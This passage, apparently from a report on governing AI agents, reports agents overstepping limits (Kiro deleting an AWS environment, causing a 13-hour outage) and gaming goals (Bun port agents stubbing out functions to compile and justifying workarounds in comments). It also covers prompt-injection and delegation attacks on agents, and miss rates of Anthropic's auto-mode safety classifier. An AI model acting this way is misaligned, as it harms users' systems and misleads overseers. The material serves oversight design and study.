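*Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2026) explains that long-standing agency law generally bars an agent from appointing a sub-agent, with two main exceptions. An agent may appoint one if the principal's words or conduct give it reason to believe that the principal consents, or in an emergency, when it can't reach the principal and must act to protect the principal's interests. In both cases, the agent is responsible to the principal for what the sub-agent does.

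OpenClaw's default settings do the opposite and allow sub-agents. Under the legal rule, the shop would have to consent before the contractor's agent could bring in other agents, and the contractor would still be liable for what they did. The law therefore requires both consent and liability, while the DeepMind proposal accepts either. The legal rule protects the shop better, and a sentence about sub-agents in the contract would satisfy the consent requirement.

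Some questions have no good precedent, such as Kolt's question of whether a sub-agent should report only to the AI agent that created it or also to the human at the top. The World Bank example is a reason to want the sub-agent to report to both.

Kolt also argues that the usual ways of controlling human agents work less well on AI. A bonus motivates a person who wants money, but an AI agent doesn't necessarily want any, and it often fails because it can't do the task, which a bonus wouldn't fix. If developers built agents that cared about their own money, those agents would have a reason to put their own interests ahead of their users', which is the conflict of interest that agency law tries to prevent. Monitoring is hard because agents can work faster and on a larger scale than people can follow. Other AI agents could do the monitoring, but they can fail in the same ways, and detecting a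 problem doesn't prevent it.

This is a serious objection to the DeepMind framework, which relies on agents having a reputation to protect. The best reply is that the incentives would work on the company behind the agent. A contractor whose agent has a bad record will lose business, so it will fix the agent or replace it. This works only if the contractor can't escape the record by registering the same agent under a new name. Tomašev and colleagues recognise that one party could create many false identities, and that an agent could earn a good record by accepting only easy jobs.

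Cheong and colleagues add that it may be hard to tell which company to blame when one firm trains the model, another hosts it, and a third turns it into an agent. They suggest holding companies strictly liable for certain kinds of harm, or making a company that controls the evidence prove that it wasn't at fault.

### Proving who authorised an action

All of these arrangements need evidence of who authorised what. *AI Identity* reported in April 2026 that no deployed protocol could prove which human had authorised an agent to take a particular action at the third or fourth hand-over. No standard ensures that companies' logs match when a chain crosses several of them. In a survey cited in the paper, only 24.4% of organisations said they could fully see how their agents communicated with one another.

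Several newer designs address this. One protocol, HDP, records the human's authorisation at the start and adds a signed entry at each hand-over. But as *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) explains, a signature shows that someone's key was used to delegate authority, not that the person intended the action that followed. If the manager signs "clear the backlog", the record can link her to a fraudulent claim she would never have approved.

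*SentinelAgent* (2026) describes a research system for US government agencies that also tries to check intent. By combining several kinds of check, it caught every attack in the researchers' own set of 516 test scenarios. The intent check was the weak part. It caught only 1.7% of malicious delegations at first, and 88.3% after training on 190 examples of government work.

The most recent test shows that a delegation chain can pass every check even after an agent has tampered with the authorisation. In *Authorization Propagation in Agent2Agent Systems*, Donno, Mehmood and Kralevska (2026) used a fictional medical claim, passed from a patient's agent to a hospital's and then to an insurer's. Their system rejected 14 of 15 attacks. In a separate experiment, they gave the hospital's agent the secret key that the participants shared to protect the authorisation. The agent raised the maximum claim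 from €120 to €9,000, and the insurer's agent accepted it. The key proved that a trusted participant had written the authorisation, but not which one.

An unforgeable signature from the patient's side would prevent this, and two draft internet standards, AIP and APS, include ways to trace authority to its source. In November 2026, Donno and colleagues still listed such proof as a requirement for stronger systems. The proposed designs address part of the gap that *AI Identity* identified, but they are drafts and prototypes, and none can show that the human would have approved of the result.

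### Keeping people in practice

A human who gets a question from a halted agent must still have the judgment to answer it. Tomašev and colleagues worry that people who delegate all their routine work will lose that ability, as Bainbridge warned in 1983. They suggest occasionally giving people tasks that an AI agent would otherwise do. Junior staff would get work slightly beyond their skills, and agents would help them less as those skills improve.

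The Decoder's *Deepmind suggests AI should occasionally assign humans busywork* described this as deliberate inefficiency, and Tomašev and colleagues themselves mention "minor inefficiencies". The objection is partly fair, because the shop uses an agent to save time, and a customer may get a slower or worse decision from someone who is out of practice.

But this practice can take little time, and it can also check the agent's work. If the manager handles one refund in 50, she decides 60 of the 3,000, which takes two hours at two minutes each. If she decides them before seeing the agent's answers, she can then compare the two. If the agent gets 5% of refunds wrong, there is a 95% chance that a random 60 will include at least one of its mistakes.

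The staff may object more strongly than the shop's owner. Tomašev and colleagues cite research linking stress and worse jobs to software that assigns work to drivers and warehouse staff. The shop can avoid some of this by letting the manager, rather than the agent, decide who does the practice refunds.

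## Permissions that shrink at each hand-over: the Bounded Agents system

Kiro is an AI coding agent that Amazon sells and also uses itself. In December 2025, it reportedly decided to "delete and recreate the environment" it was working on at Amazon Web Services (AWS), the company's cloud division. A service that customers used then went down for 13 hours. According to GeekWire, the Financial Times first reported the incident in February 2026, citing four people familiar with the matter.

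Kiro normally needs two people to approve a change. This time, according to Gizmodo's *Amazon Reportedly Pins the Blame for AI-Caused Outage on Humans*, Kiro was working with an engineer who had broader permissions than junior colleagues. Amazon's systems treated Kiro as an extension of that engineer, so it had the same access and could make the change without approval.

Amazon replied that the cause was "user error", specifically misconfigured access controls, and that the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or with manual work. Only Cost Explorer, which shows customers their spending, was affected, and no customer asked about it. The outage affected one of two regions in mainland China, according to a Reuters report in The Standard, *Amazons cloud unit hit was hit by least two outages*. Amazon also said that Kiro asks for authorization by default but that the engineer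 had "broader permissions than expected", according to Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools*.

The two accounts disagree about blame but mostly agree about permissions. Amazon is right that a person with this access could have deleted the same environment. But a company may give an experienced engineer broad access because it trusts the engineer to hesitate before deleting anything important, and that trust doesn't automatically extend to the engineer's software. Amazon did not say who misconfigured the access, so it may not have been the engineer who ran Kiro.

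Amazon has since required a colleague to review access to production systems, the ones customers use. In March 2026, Fortune (2026) reported on further outages, and Amazon said only one of them involved AI. The company blamed its own systems for letting a user error have "broader impact than it should have". This is a permissions problem whether a person or an agent makes the error.

### Least privilege

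Security engineers have long followed the principle of least privilege, which is that a person or program should have only the permissions its task requires. This is harder to apply to an agent, because the permissions it needs depend on how it decides to do the task. Zhou and Zhang (2026), in *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, a survey of the field, give the example of an agent writing a report. It could process a few approved records on the company's own computers, or it could fetch a much larger dataset and send it to an outside analysis service. The agent may need every permission in the second plan to carry out that plan, but the task doesn't require them.

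They recommend that the agent look for a plan that is good enough and needs only permissions the agent already has. This condition is written A(π) ⊆ G, where A(π) is the set of permissions the plan requires and G is the set the agent has. If the agent can't find such a plan, it should ask for more access or a smaller task. Kiro's plan needed permission to delete a whole environment. Without that permission, Kiro would have had to find a smaller repair or ask a human, though nobody outside Amazon knows whether a smaller repair would have worked.

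An agent can have fewer permissions than its user only if the system can tell the two apart. In December 2026, a year after the outage, AWS previewed separate identities for individual agents, according to KBY Technologies' *AWS IAM for Agents, Bedrock Gateway and Greenlight* (2026).

### What a token records

OAuth, the protocol that South and colleagues wanted to adapt for agents, has had an extension for passing work along a chain, called token exchange, since 2020. When one agent hands a task to another, a server can issue a new token that lists everyone acting in the chain. The shop's payment company could then see that the paying agent acts for the main agent, which acts for the contractor's engineer. The token can also restrict who may act for whom.

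*Bounded Agents* (Muruaga, 2026) points out that token exchange has no rule that permissions must shrink at each hand-over, and that it can't forbid a combination of permitted actions or take account of what an agent has already done. It leaves these controls to each application. For example, an agent with a token for reading documents and sending email can read a confidential document and email it to a stranger, because the token is valid for both steps.

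### A chain that starts with a person

Muruaga, an independent researcher, assumes that some agent will eventually follow a malicious instruction, and asks how much harm it could then do. An instruction to the model is no protection, as Summer Yue found with her inbox. The Bounded Agents system therefore sends every tool call through a gateway, a program outside the model that allows or refuses the call.

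The system treats a task as a chain of principals. (Muruaga uses "principal" for every person or agent in the chain, a broader sense than elsewhere in this report.) The first, p₀, is a human. The main agent is p₁, and p₂, p₃ and so on are sub-agents. Each has a scope with four parts:

S = (R, A, D, X)

- R is the set of resources it may use.
- A is the set of action types it may take.
- D is the set of data classes it may handle, such as public or confidential.
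- X is a list of pairs of action types that must not both occur in one session, which is a single run of the task.

When an agent hands over work, the gateway combines that agent's scope with the scope defined for the new agent's role:

S₁ ⊓ S₂ = (R₁ ∩ R₂, A₁ ∩ A₂, D₁ ∩ D₂, X₁ ∪ X₂)

The new agent gets only the permissions that appear in both scopes, and it gets every prohibition that appears in either. The gateway calculates this, so an agent can't gain more access through persuasion.

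Suppose the support manager hands the refund backlog to a main agent, which passes it to a claims agent, which passes the approved claims to a payments agent.

| | Resources (R) | Actions (A) | Data (D) | Forbidden together (X) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manager | Mailbox, orders, delivery records, payment system, staff files | Read, change card, issue voucher, pay refund, delete | Public, customer, staff | Nothing |
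| Main agent | Mailbox, orders, delivery records, payment system | Read, change card, issue voucher, pay refund | Public, customer | Change card + pay refund |
| Claims agent | Orders, delivery records, payment system | Read, change card, issue voucher, pay refund | Public, customer | Change card + pay refund; issue voucher + pay refund |
| Payments agent | Orders, payment system | Read, change card, pay refund | Customer | The same two pairs |

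If the contractor carelessly copied the manager's permissions into the claims agent's role, that role would include staff files and deletion. The claims agent would still get neither, because the main agent doesn't have those permissions to pass on. The rule also means that the claims agent must have permission to pay refunds, even though it never pays anyone, so that it can pass that permission on to the payments agent. It would be safer for the main agent to start the payments agent directly.

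Suppose a fraudster poses as a customer who has a new card and wants a refund. The payments agent is allowed to change the card on an order, since customers do get new cards, and to pay refunds. But if it changes the card and then tries to pay a refund, the gateway refuses the payment. The gateway keeps one history for the whole session, so it would also refuse if the claims agent had changed the card.

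This protection is crude because the prohibition covers types of action, not individual orders. Once an agent changes one honest customer's card, no agent in that session can pay anyone a refund. The shop could run a separate session for each of the 3,000 requests, but then a fraudster could ask for the new card in one message and the refund in another. Muruaga tested an attack that split two actions across sessions, and it succeeded. The manager could declare in advance that the task needs both actions, but that would lift the prohibition for everyone, including the fraudster. The best solution is probably for a human to handle card changes.

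### Six ceilings and a proof

The scope limits what kinds of things an agent can do, and a delegation budget limits how much it can do. The budget has six ceilings, which the gateway sets at the start and the agents can't raise. The values here are made up.

| Ceiling | For the refund task |
|---|---|
| Delegation depth | Three hand-overs |
| Total blast radius | A limit on the combined damage score of everything the agents use |
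| Irreversible effects | 50 refunds |
| Sensitivity of data | Customer data, but nothing more sensitive |
| Combinations across domains | A limit on mixing, say, payments with marketing |
| Computing cost | $20 |

Engineers use "blast radius" to mean how far the damage from a failure can spread. Each resource gets a blast-radius score from 0 to 1, based on how many people or systems it affects, how hard the damage would be to undo, and how sensitive the data is. In Muruaga's illustration, a calendar entry scores 0.14, a customer record 0.72 and a production database 0.88.

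The main theorem, blast-radius monotonicity, says that an agent can never reach more than the agent above it. An agent's reach is the set of resources that are in its scope and that it can still afford:

BR(pᵢ) = R(pᵢ) ∩ {r : blast(r) ≤ ceiling(pᵢ) − used(pᵢ)}

The first set can't grow at a hand-over, because combining two scopes keeps only the resources they share. The remaining budget can't grow either, because the ceiling never rises and each agent's total includes whatever the agents above it have used. With less budget left, an agent has enough for the same resources or fewer. Both sets therefore shrink or stay the same, and so does their overlap. The same argument applies to every later hand-over.

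Suppose the main agent's ceiling is 2 and the ceiling falls by 30% at each hand-over, the paper's default. The claims agent then has a ceiling of 1.4 and the payments agent 0.98. If the agents have already used 0.4, the three have 1.6, 1.0 and 0.58 left. A customer record at 0.72 is within the claims agent's remaining limit but not the payments agent's.

A sub-agent must inherit the used budget, or an agent that had used up its budget could start a sub-agent with a fresh one. But the theorem allows an agent's reach to stay the same at every hand-over, so if someone gives every role full access, the proof is still valid but provides no protection.

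I also think the blast-radius ceiling works badly for long, repetitive jobs. If each of 3,000 requests uses a customer record, the agents need a budget of 3,000 × 0.72 = 2,160. No resource scores more than 1, so the ceiling blocks nothing until the budget is almost gone. This is another reason to run one session per request.

The gateway allows an action only if all six of these conditions hold:

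- The request comes from an identified member of the chain.
- The action is within the agent's scope and budget and doesn't complete a forbidden combination.
- The request belongs to this task and isn't a copy from another one.
- A human has approved this exact action, if its impact score is above a set threshold.
- The gateway can record the action.
- The action fits the task that the human declared at the start.

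The approval threshold determines how much work the human has. Muruaga suggests setting it so that fewer than 15% of actions need approval. For 3,000 refunds, that could still mean almost 450 approvals, or about 15 hours of work at two minutes each.

### What the tests found

Muruaga evaluated the system on 3,154 instances, most of them from public benchmarks. The most demanding test simulated an attacker who had taken over the model completely. After the agent's first legitimate step, the test software inserted the attacker's action directly, whether or not the model would have fallen for the attack.

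| Attack | Success without the system | Success with it |
|---|---|---|
| Data theft, 544 prepared cases | 100% | 0% |
| Other direct harm, 510 prepared cases | 100% | 60.4% |
| Theft of data or money, model taken over | 75–100% | 0% |
| Destruction, model taken over | 38.6% | 4.0% |
| Manipulation, such as false calendar entries, model taken over | 90.5% | 12.1% |

Data theft usually takes two steps, reading the data and sending it out, so forbidding the combination stops it. The system does much worse against harm that takes only one permitted action, which is why 60.4% of the direct-harm cases still succeeded.

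On an idle laptop, 99% of the system's checks took no more than 0.24 milliseconds, not counting the time for the model or the network. But the agent completed fewer tasks with the system in place. Muruaga ran Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 949 combinations of a user's task and an attack. The completion rate was 13.9 percentage points lower than without the system when the system refused every action that needed approval, and 8.6 points lower when a simulated human approved those actions. In the stricter setting, completion fell from 68.8% to 50.0% on banking tasks but by only 4 points on travel tasks.

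Having a simulated human available to approve actions therefore recovered 5.3 points. But the simulated human approved every action that lacked only approval, so the test doesn't show whether a real person would catch a bad request.

Muruaga also compared Bounded Agents with Progent, a system that checks each tool call against written rules. Both reduced successful attacks to zero, and agents using Progent completed slightly more tasks. So the case for Bounded Agents rests more on its proofs about delegation chains than on its results with a single agent.

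### What the guarantee depends on

The proofs assume that attackers can't compromise the gateway, the keys, the logs or the service that identifies the agents, and that someone has configured all of these correctly. Amazon says a misconfiguration caused the Kiro outage. Bounded Agents would have helped if someone had defined a separate, narrower role for Kiro, or if deleting an environment had scored high enough to need approval, but not if the same misconfiguration had given Kiro's role full access.

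The list of forbidden combinations must also be complete. When Muruaga removed a single pair, the success rate of data theft rose from 0% to 39.9%. In the tests that simulated a complete takeover, 18 attacks succeeded despite the system. Four succeeded because a pair was missing from the list. The other 14 used the same type of action as the user's task, so the system couldn't distinguish the two. Each domain needed only three to nine pairs, plus up to eight longer sequences for attacks that take an extra step to avoid a forbidden pair.

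The theorem compares each agent with the one above it, but agents working side by side can exceed a limit together. Zhou and Zhang describe an agent that may buy one item and gives two sub-agents permission to buy one each. Both sub-agents obey their limits, but the user gets two items. To prevent this, the system must check the shared limit and reserve part of it in a single step, so that two agents can't both claim the last purchase. Zhou and Zhang note that Bounded Agents also depends on the gateway deciding requests one at a time.

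A limit can also disappear on its way to the service that should enforce it. Suppose a user lets an agent send one summary to Alice, but the system turns this into a credential that allows sending any mail. The mail service can then check the credential correctly and still deliver confidential data to Bob. In the refund task, a $200 cap has no effect if the payment company receives only a key that permits refunds of any size.

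### Tracing every permission to a person

Ibrahim and Li (2026), in *Overlaying Governance*, start from the human's own access. The two Huawei researchers store people, agents, files and delegations as a graph and search it each time an agent asks for something. An agent may open a file only if all three of these are true at that moment:

- Some human has permission to open the file.
- An unbroken chain of valid delegations leads from that human to the agent.
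- The agent has an active session in the part of the organisation the file belongs to.

In the paper's example, Alice delegates a software task to a planning agent, which lets one agent read documents and another change code. A document contains a hidden instruction to publish the code. The reading agent may try to follow the instruction, but it can't access the code because nobody delegated that permission to it.

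The graph is better suited to withdrawing access than Bounded Agents, which works from permissions set when the session starts. With the graph, if Alice leaves the project or her delegation expires, every agent that depends on her loses access at the next check. An organisation can also add the graph to its existing permissions without rewriting them. In tests on artificial data modelled on Google Drive and Slack, the median check took less than 7 milliseconds, even with about 786,000 recorded relationships.

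The design is looser in other respects. It has no built-in list of forbidden combinations and no shared budget, and it leaves each organisation to define what counts as a narrower permission. The proof also guarantees only that some human with access is at the top of the agent's delegation chain. If Alice and Bob both delegate to the same agent, the rules as written apparently allow it to use Bob's access while working for Alice. An investigator would then trace the access to Bob, who was authorised but knew nothing about the task.

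The two designs could work together, with the graph establishing whose permissions an agent is using and the gateway limiting what it does with them. Zhou and Zhang explain that withdrawing a permission can block future reads, but it can't recall information that somebody has already received and doesn't cancel a request that another company is already processing. If a payment request times out, it may be unclear whether the money went out, so the shop should count it as spent until the payment company confirms the outcome.

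### Limited harm with nobody in control

The agent that refuses polite customers whose sofas never arrived would pass every check in both designs, because a gateway examines the actions an agent proposes, and failing to pay a valid claim isn't an action. Muruaga acknowledges that Bounded Agents doesn't judge whether a permitted action is the right one. Someone would have to read the refusals to notice the problem, and then have the authority to change how the agent decides.

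A chain that begins with a human doesn't guarantee that she is still paying attention. After the manager starts the session, Bounded Agents involves her only when an action scores above the approval threshold. She could be asleep or have left the company, and the agents could keep paying small refunds until the budget ran out or the session expired. Ibrahim and Li would cut the agents off if the shop cancelled her access, but not if she stopped paying attention. Their chain shows whose authority the agent uses, but the tracing condition for meaningful human control requires more of her than granting that authority.

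Narrow permissions may also protect only some of the people an agent could harm. The virtual machine that MJ Rathbun's operator described protected the operator's files but did not protect Scott Shambaugh. Whoever sets the permissions decides whose losses to limit, so a company that considers only its own systems may leave its agents free to harm other people.

Still, narrow permissions make control much more practical, because the human has fewer actions to worry about. *How We Learned to Trust an AI Agent to Triage Production Incidents* (Somarouthu, 2026) describes how Kiro's developers use an agent to investigate faults in their own service. When an alarm went off at 2:33 on a Sunday morning, the agent produced a diagnosis and a recommended action in less than 14 minutes, though the engineer on duty still had to decide whether the diagnosis was right. Of all the agent's tool calls, 96.9%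 only read information. That leaves 31 in every 1,000 that could change anything, and the team can require permission for those. This is the team's own account, and the task suits agents well because investigating a fault is mostly reading.

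## Coding agents: approving each action or checking the result

The agent that Kiro's developers use to investigate faults mostly reads, so they can hold back the few actions that change anything without making it much less useful. A coding agent that builds software constantly changes files and runs commands. Programmers therefore faced the conflict between control and usefulness early, and they have left the best records of it. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that software engineering accounted for nearly half of the tool calls (single uses of a tool by an agent) in a sample from companies that build on Anthropic's models.

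A programmer can approve each of a coding agent's actions before it happens, or let the agent work and check the result. Approving each action lets her veto any step, but she has to be present throughout.

### How a coding agent asks

Suppose a programmer tells Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to fix a broken login page. The agent can read the project's files without asking. When the model writes a command that would change a file or run a program, the surrounding software shows her the command and holds it until she responds. She can allow it, refuse it, or tell the software not to ask again about commands of that kind. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* says the original default was to ask before every file change and every terminal command, so a long job would keep stopping for her approval.

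She can also switch on automatic approval for a whole session. People who had used Claude Code fewer than 50 times did this in about 20% of sessions, and people on their 750th session did so over 40% of the time. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of its turns, compared with 5% for people on roughly their tenth session. A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted. The median turn took about 45 seconds. The longest 0.1% of turns lasted more than 25 minutes in early October 2025 and more than 45 minutes by January 2026.

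Anthropic concludes that as people gain experience, they stop approving each step and start watching for trouble. Its data on why people interrupt the agent only partly support this. In 32% of interruptions the user supplied a correction or missing technical context, and in 17% the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Other users stopped it because they already had what they needed. Anthropic acknowledges that experienced users may also attempt harder tasks that need more steering. These users still let about 91% of turns run without interrupting, and nobody knows how many of those they watched.

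The agent also stops on its own to ask the user questions. Anthropic found that Claude Code does this more than twice as often on the hardest tasks as on the easiest, and that on hard tasks it does so more often than users interrupt it. This helps only when the agent can tell that it is unsure.

### Approval fatigue

People who answer many prompts stop paying attention to what they approve, which programmers call approval fatigue. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93% of Claude Code's prompts, and the company's later announcement, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), reports 97%. These figures alone are weak evidence of fatigue, since most commands are harmless and should be approved. But when Claude Code presented a plan for a whole job, users rejected 39% of the plans. People do read and object when asked about what they want done,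 though they seem to do so much less when asked whether a particular line of a command is safe.

To measure the effect, Anthropic had a research company recruit 1,053 paid professional testers for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not on what. Partway through each session, the software replaced one prompt's text with a clearly dangerous command, and only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. They refused about 17% of the time early in a session, but only about 5% of the time after 50 or more prompts. Most support managers would therefore probably start approving refunds without checking them before the 400th.

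The testers worked in a test environment, where they had nothing of their own to lose. A programmer about to wipe her own database would probably check more carefully, so 13.6% may be too low for real work. Low stakes are less likely to explain the decline over the session, because they were just as low at the start. The decline also fits what investigators found about safety drivers in automated cars, whose attention faded while nothing went wrong.

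Many people avoid approval prompts altogether. By June 2026, about half of the active users of Claude Code's terminal version had written standing rules that approve certain commands in advance, and many of these rules allowed practically anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with all permission checks switched off. Requiring approval for every action can therefore leave users with less control than requiring it rarely, because users turn the prompts off.

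Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that overseeing agents weakens the abilities people need to do it well. They propose designing for the overseer, with deliberate pauses at a few important points, rotation of reviewers, and practice that maintains people's own skills. The paper reviews other research and doesn't test these measures on coding agents. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) adds that oversight can fail in this way long before any particular failure reveals it. For example, a company could have a full record of approvals without knowing that the approver had stopped reading what they approved.

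### A classifier in place of the prompts

Anthropic responded with auto mode, which it launched in March 2026 and made the default for most individual and team users of Claude Code in August. Auto mode replaces most approval prompts with a classifier, in this case a language model that sorts commands into those to allow and those to block.

The agent can read files and edit them inside the project folder without a check, because the programmer can undo those edits later. Almost everything else, including terminal commands, web requests and new sub-agents, goes to the classifier. The classifier first runs a quick check that leans towards blocking. If that check blocks the action, the classifier checks it again with more careful reasoning. If the second check also blocks it, the agent receives the reason and has to find a safer way. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in one session, the software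 stops the agent and asks the human. If the agent has no screen where it can ask a human, the software ends the run.

The classifier receives the user's messages and the commands the agent tries to run, but not the agent's explanations, so those explanations can't lead it to a bad decision. Suppose a user asks the agent to "clean up old branches", meaning old copies of the code on her own machine, and the agent starts deleting shared copies on the company's server. The classifier should block this, because her request was vague and the deletion may be permanent.

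Anthropic has published several error rates, which come from different tests and from versions of the classifier several months apart.

| Test | Errors |
|---|---|
| 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic's staff | Blocked 0.4% of harmless actions |
| 52 real cases where an agent went beyond what the user wanted | Allowed 17% |
| 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data | Allowed 5.7% |
| The 1,053 dangerous commands from the study of testers | Allowed 11% |
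| Artificial attacks by Apollo Research, after Anthropic had improved the classifier | Allowed 7% |

The 17% miss rate is the most relevant because it comes from actions agents had really attempted. It is also the least certain, since it amounts to nine misses out of 52, which is consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly treated it as something the user had agreed to. For example, one user had said to clean up a proposed change, and the classifier treated that as permission to overwrite the project's history.

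The second look is for the user's convenience. With the quick check alone, the classifier missed only 6.6% of the 52 actions, but it blocked 8.5% of harmless ones. Anthropic accepted more misses in exchange for far fewer interruptions, much as Uber's engineers did when they delayed the car's braking. A wrong block has milder consequences here, because the agent usually just tries another way.

Suppose an agent runs 10,000 commands, ten of them dangerous. At ten seconds a prompt, a human who behaved like the testers would spend almost 28 hours on approvals and stop one or two of the dangerous commands. A classifier with the rates from the study of testers and from Anthropic's staff would stop about nine and wrongly block about 40 harmless commands. As Willison pointed out, 11% of the harmful actions would still get through.

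Adding human review to the classifier would have helped very little. The testers caught only six commands that the classifier missed, so the two together would have stopped 943 of the 1,053, compared with 937 for the classifier alone. Restoring the prompts is therefore unlikely to fix many of the classifier's mistakes. This doesn't apply to a careful reviewer with real stakes, and Anthropic concedes that auto mode is "arguably a regression" for someone who checks every action carefully.

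Evidence from ordinary use supports the same conclusion but is weaker. Anthropic had a model grade the harm in sessions that its safety systems had already flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of the auto mode sessions. Among business customers that adopted auto mode, people using it also submitted about 25% more proposed code changes. These users weren't randomly assigned to a mode, so the more skilled ones may have chosen auto mode. Anthropic also did or commissioned most of this research, and it earns more when agents run for longer.

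If the figures are roughly right, though, auto mode reduces usefulness much less than the narrow permissions of Bounded Agents did. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* reports that at Gusto, a software company, auto mode blocked an action in about 10% of sessions, while jobs that used to stall on approvals ran without interruption.

### Who is in control when software approves?

The classifier can't be the responsible controller, because it isn't a person and can't be held accountable. The user still chooses the task, and the classifier accepts only her messages as permission. She can interrupt the agent and change the rules. Anthropic wrote the fixed part of the classifier's instructions and more than 20 default rules about what to block, and it chose the default setting. An employer can fix the setting for everyone, as Garner Health did for its 550 employees.

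A person who sets sensible limits and can stop the agent has more control than one who clicks "approve" 300 times without reading. But the tracing condition requires someone to understand what the system can do. A user who chose auto mode after reading the error rates meets that condition fairly well, while one who found it already switched on may not know that it uses a classifier.

Whoever made the decision should then be responsible for it. If a user leaves auto mode on while the agent changes a live payment system, she should be responsible, because Anthropic advises people to review such changes themselves. If the classifier interprets "clean up" as "overwrite the history", the mistake lies in a product that Anthropic designed and turned on for her. The announcement gives the classifier's error rates but offers no compensation for errors, so in practice the user bears the loss.

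Auto mode also handles delegation to sub-agents better than an ordinary prompt would. A sub-agent gets its instructions from the main agent, and to a classifier checking only the sub-agent, those instructions look like a human's. Anthropic therefore runs the check when the main agent hands over the task, while the user's words are still available for comparison. It runs another check when the results come back, in case the sub-agent was hijacked by something it read.

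### Half a million lines in 11 days

Even a perfect classifier would show only that each command was safe to run, not that the resulting program works. In May 2026 Jarred Sumner tested whether the result would work in an extreme case. Sumner created Bun, a widely used program for running and building JavaScript software, which had long suffered from crashes and memory leaks. Bun was written in Zig, a programming language that requires programmers to release each piece of memory by hand. Another language, Rust, catches many memory mistakes before the program runs. Bun contained 535,496 lines of Zig, and Sumner thought porting it to Rust by hand would take three engineers a year.

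In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Sumner (2026) reports that he did the rewrite in 11 days with Claude agents, running about 64 at a time at the peak. Anthropic had bought Bun in December 2025, so Sumner was describing his employer's product, and he was using a model that Anthropic had not yet released. However, Bun's code is public, and his account includes the failures.

Sumner first spent about three hours discussing with Claude how to translate each common pattern from Zig to Rust, and the discussion became a written guide. Agents then traced how long every piece of data had to stay in memory and recorded their findings in a second document. Sumner read through both documents, then tried the method on three of the 1,448 files before applying it to the rest.

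For each file, one agent wrote the translation. Two others saw only the finished change, without the first agent's reasoning, and were told to find problems in it. A fourth applied their corrections. Sumner ran four groups of 16 agents in separate copies of the project. An outside account, The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?*, reports that the translation took about two days. None of the code worked at that point, and getting it to compile, run and pass Bun's tests took most of the remaining time.

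Those tests were the main reason the project was possible. Bun's developers had written them in TypeScript, a third language, so the same tests could run against the old program and the new one. On one version of Linux, the suite had 60,624 tests that made almost 1.4 million checks. In the first full run on the project's test servers, 972 test files failed, and two days later only 23 were still failing. Sumner merged the port when every test passed on all six combinations of operating system and processor. Before merging, he confirmed that the tests were really running and that nobody had deleted or skipped any.

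### What one engineer could read

Measured by the 535,496 lines of Zig they ported in 11 days, the agents produced about 48,700 lines a day. A careful reviewer might manage 400 lines an hour, so she would need more than 120 hours to read each day's output. *ParallelPilot* (Long, Shi and colleagues, 2026) cites a much faster estimate of 20 to 40 lines a minute, but even at 40 she would need about 20 hours. The finished port added 1,009,272 lines to the project, nearly twice the Zig count, so at the careful reviewer's pace each day's output would actually take about 230 hours to read.

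Sumner therefore read selectively. He looked through the agents' output for signs of trouble, checked whether the reviewing agents were catching real differences, and read what he calls "a lot of the code" next to the original. When he found a mistake, he usually changed the instructions that had produced it and let the agents redo the work.

Sumner's reading mattered because the agents found ways to satisfy a goal without achieving its purpose. When he told them to get the code to compile, some replaced the functions that wouldn't compile with empty stand-ins. They also wrote long comments to justify their workarounds. A supervisor who looked only at the falling number of errors would have thought the job was going very well. Sumner told the reviewers to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph of explanation, and the problem stopped within a few hours.

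The port introduced 19 known faults, all of which Sumner's team had fixed by July. One of them is a good argument for having a human read the code. An agent had used a temporary number where the original program calculated the right one, and said so in a comment beside it. This cut the number of file names Bun could handle from 8.4 million to about 270,000, and some real projects hit the limit. Neither the tests nor the reviewing agents caught the fault, but a human who read the comment might well have stopped to question it.

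Nineteen is still a small number for a million lines, and the new version fixed 128 faults that the old one had. Sumner estimated that the port cost about $165,000 at list prices. He thinks the realistic alternative was never doing the port.

### How many agents one person can supervise

Management researchers use the term span of control for the number of workers one manager can supervise effectively. Tomašev and colleagues apply the term to AI, asking how many agents a human expert can oversee without too much fatigue or too many errors. They expect the answer to depend on the task and on how much accuracy matters.

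Long and colleagues measured something similar at Microsoft. They first interviewed 14 developers who regularly ran several coding agents at once. The most common number was three, though one developer had delegated small, separate jobs to 20. All 14 said that keeping track took real effort. They forgot what they had asked for in another window, or found that an agent had been waiting for an answer.

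In the experiment that followed, 16 other developers each spent up to 20 minutes on a set of six small programming jobs, once with ordinary tools and once with a planning screen and a dashboard that flagged agents that needed attention.

| | Ordinary tools | With the dashboard |
|---|---|---|
| Most agents used at once, on average | 2.31 | 3.25 |
| Agents the developers thought they could comfortably supervise | 2.56 | 4.00 |
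| Jobs completed, out of six | 4.19 | 5.69 |
| Feeling of control, on a scale of 1 to 7 | 3.94 | 4.31 |

The first three differences are statistically significant, but the last isn't. The developers got more done without feeling more able to redirect the agents. The study didn't ask them to review the code, so it measured how many agents people can keep busy, which is probably more than they can control.

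The kind of check strongly affects how many agents one person can oversee. If an agent works alone for W minutes and then needs R minutes of a person's attention, that person can keep up with about (W + R)/R agents. Suppose each agent works alone for 12 minutes and produces 400 lines of code.

| How she checks the work | Attention needed | Agents she can supervise |
|---|---|---|
| Reads every line | 60 minutes | 1.2 |
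| Reads a summary and the riskiest part | 6 minutes | 3 |
| Looks at whether the tests passed | 1 minute | 13 |

Sumner's 64 agents far exceed these figures, but at the peak they were running in just four workflows. The 16 agents in each workflow had the same instructions, so when he corrected the instructions he corrected all 16. Four is also the number that Long's developers thought they could comfortably handle. A person can apparently direct many more agents when they are all doing the same kind of work, though a bad instruction also reaches all of them.

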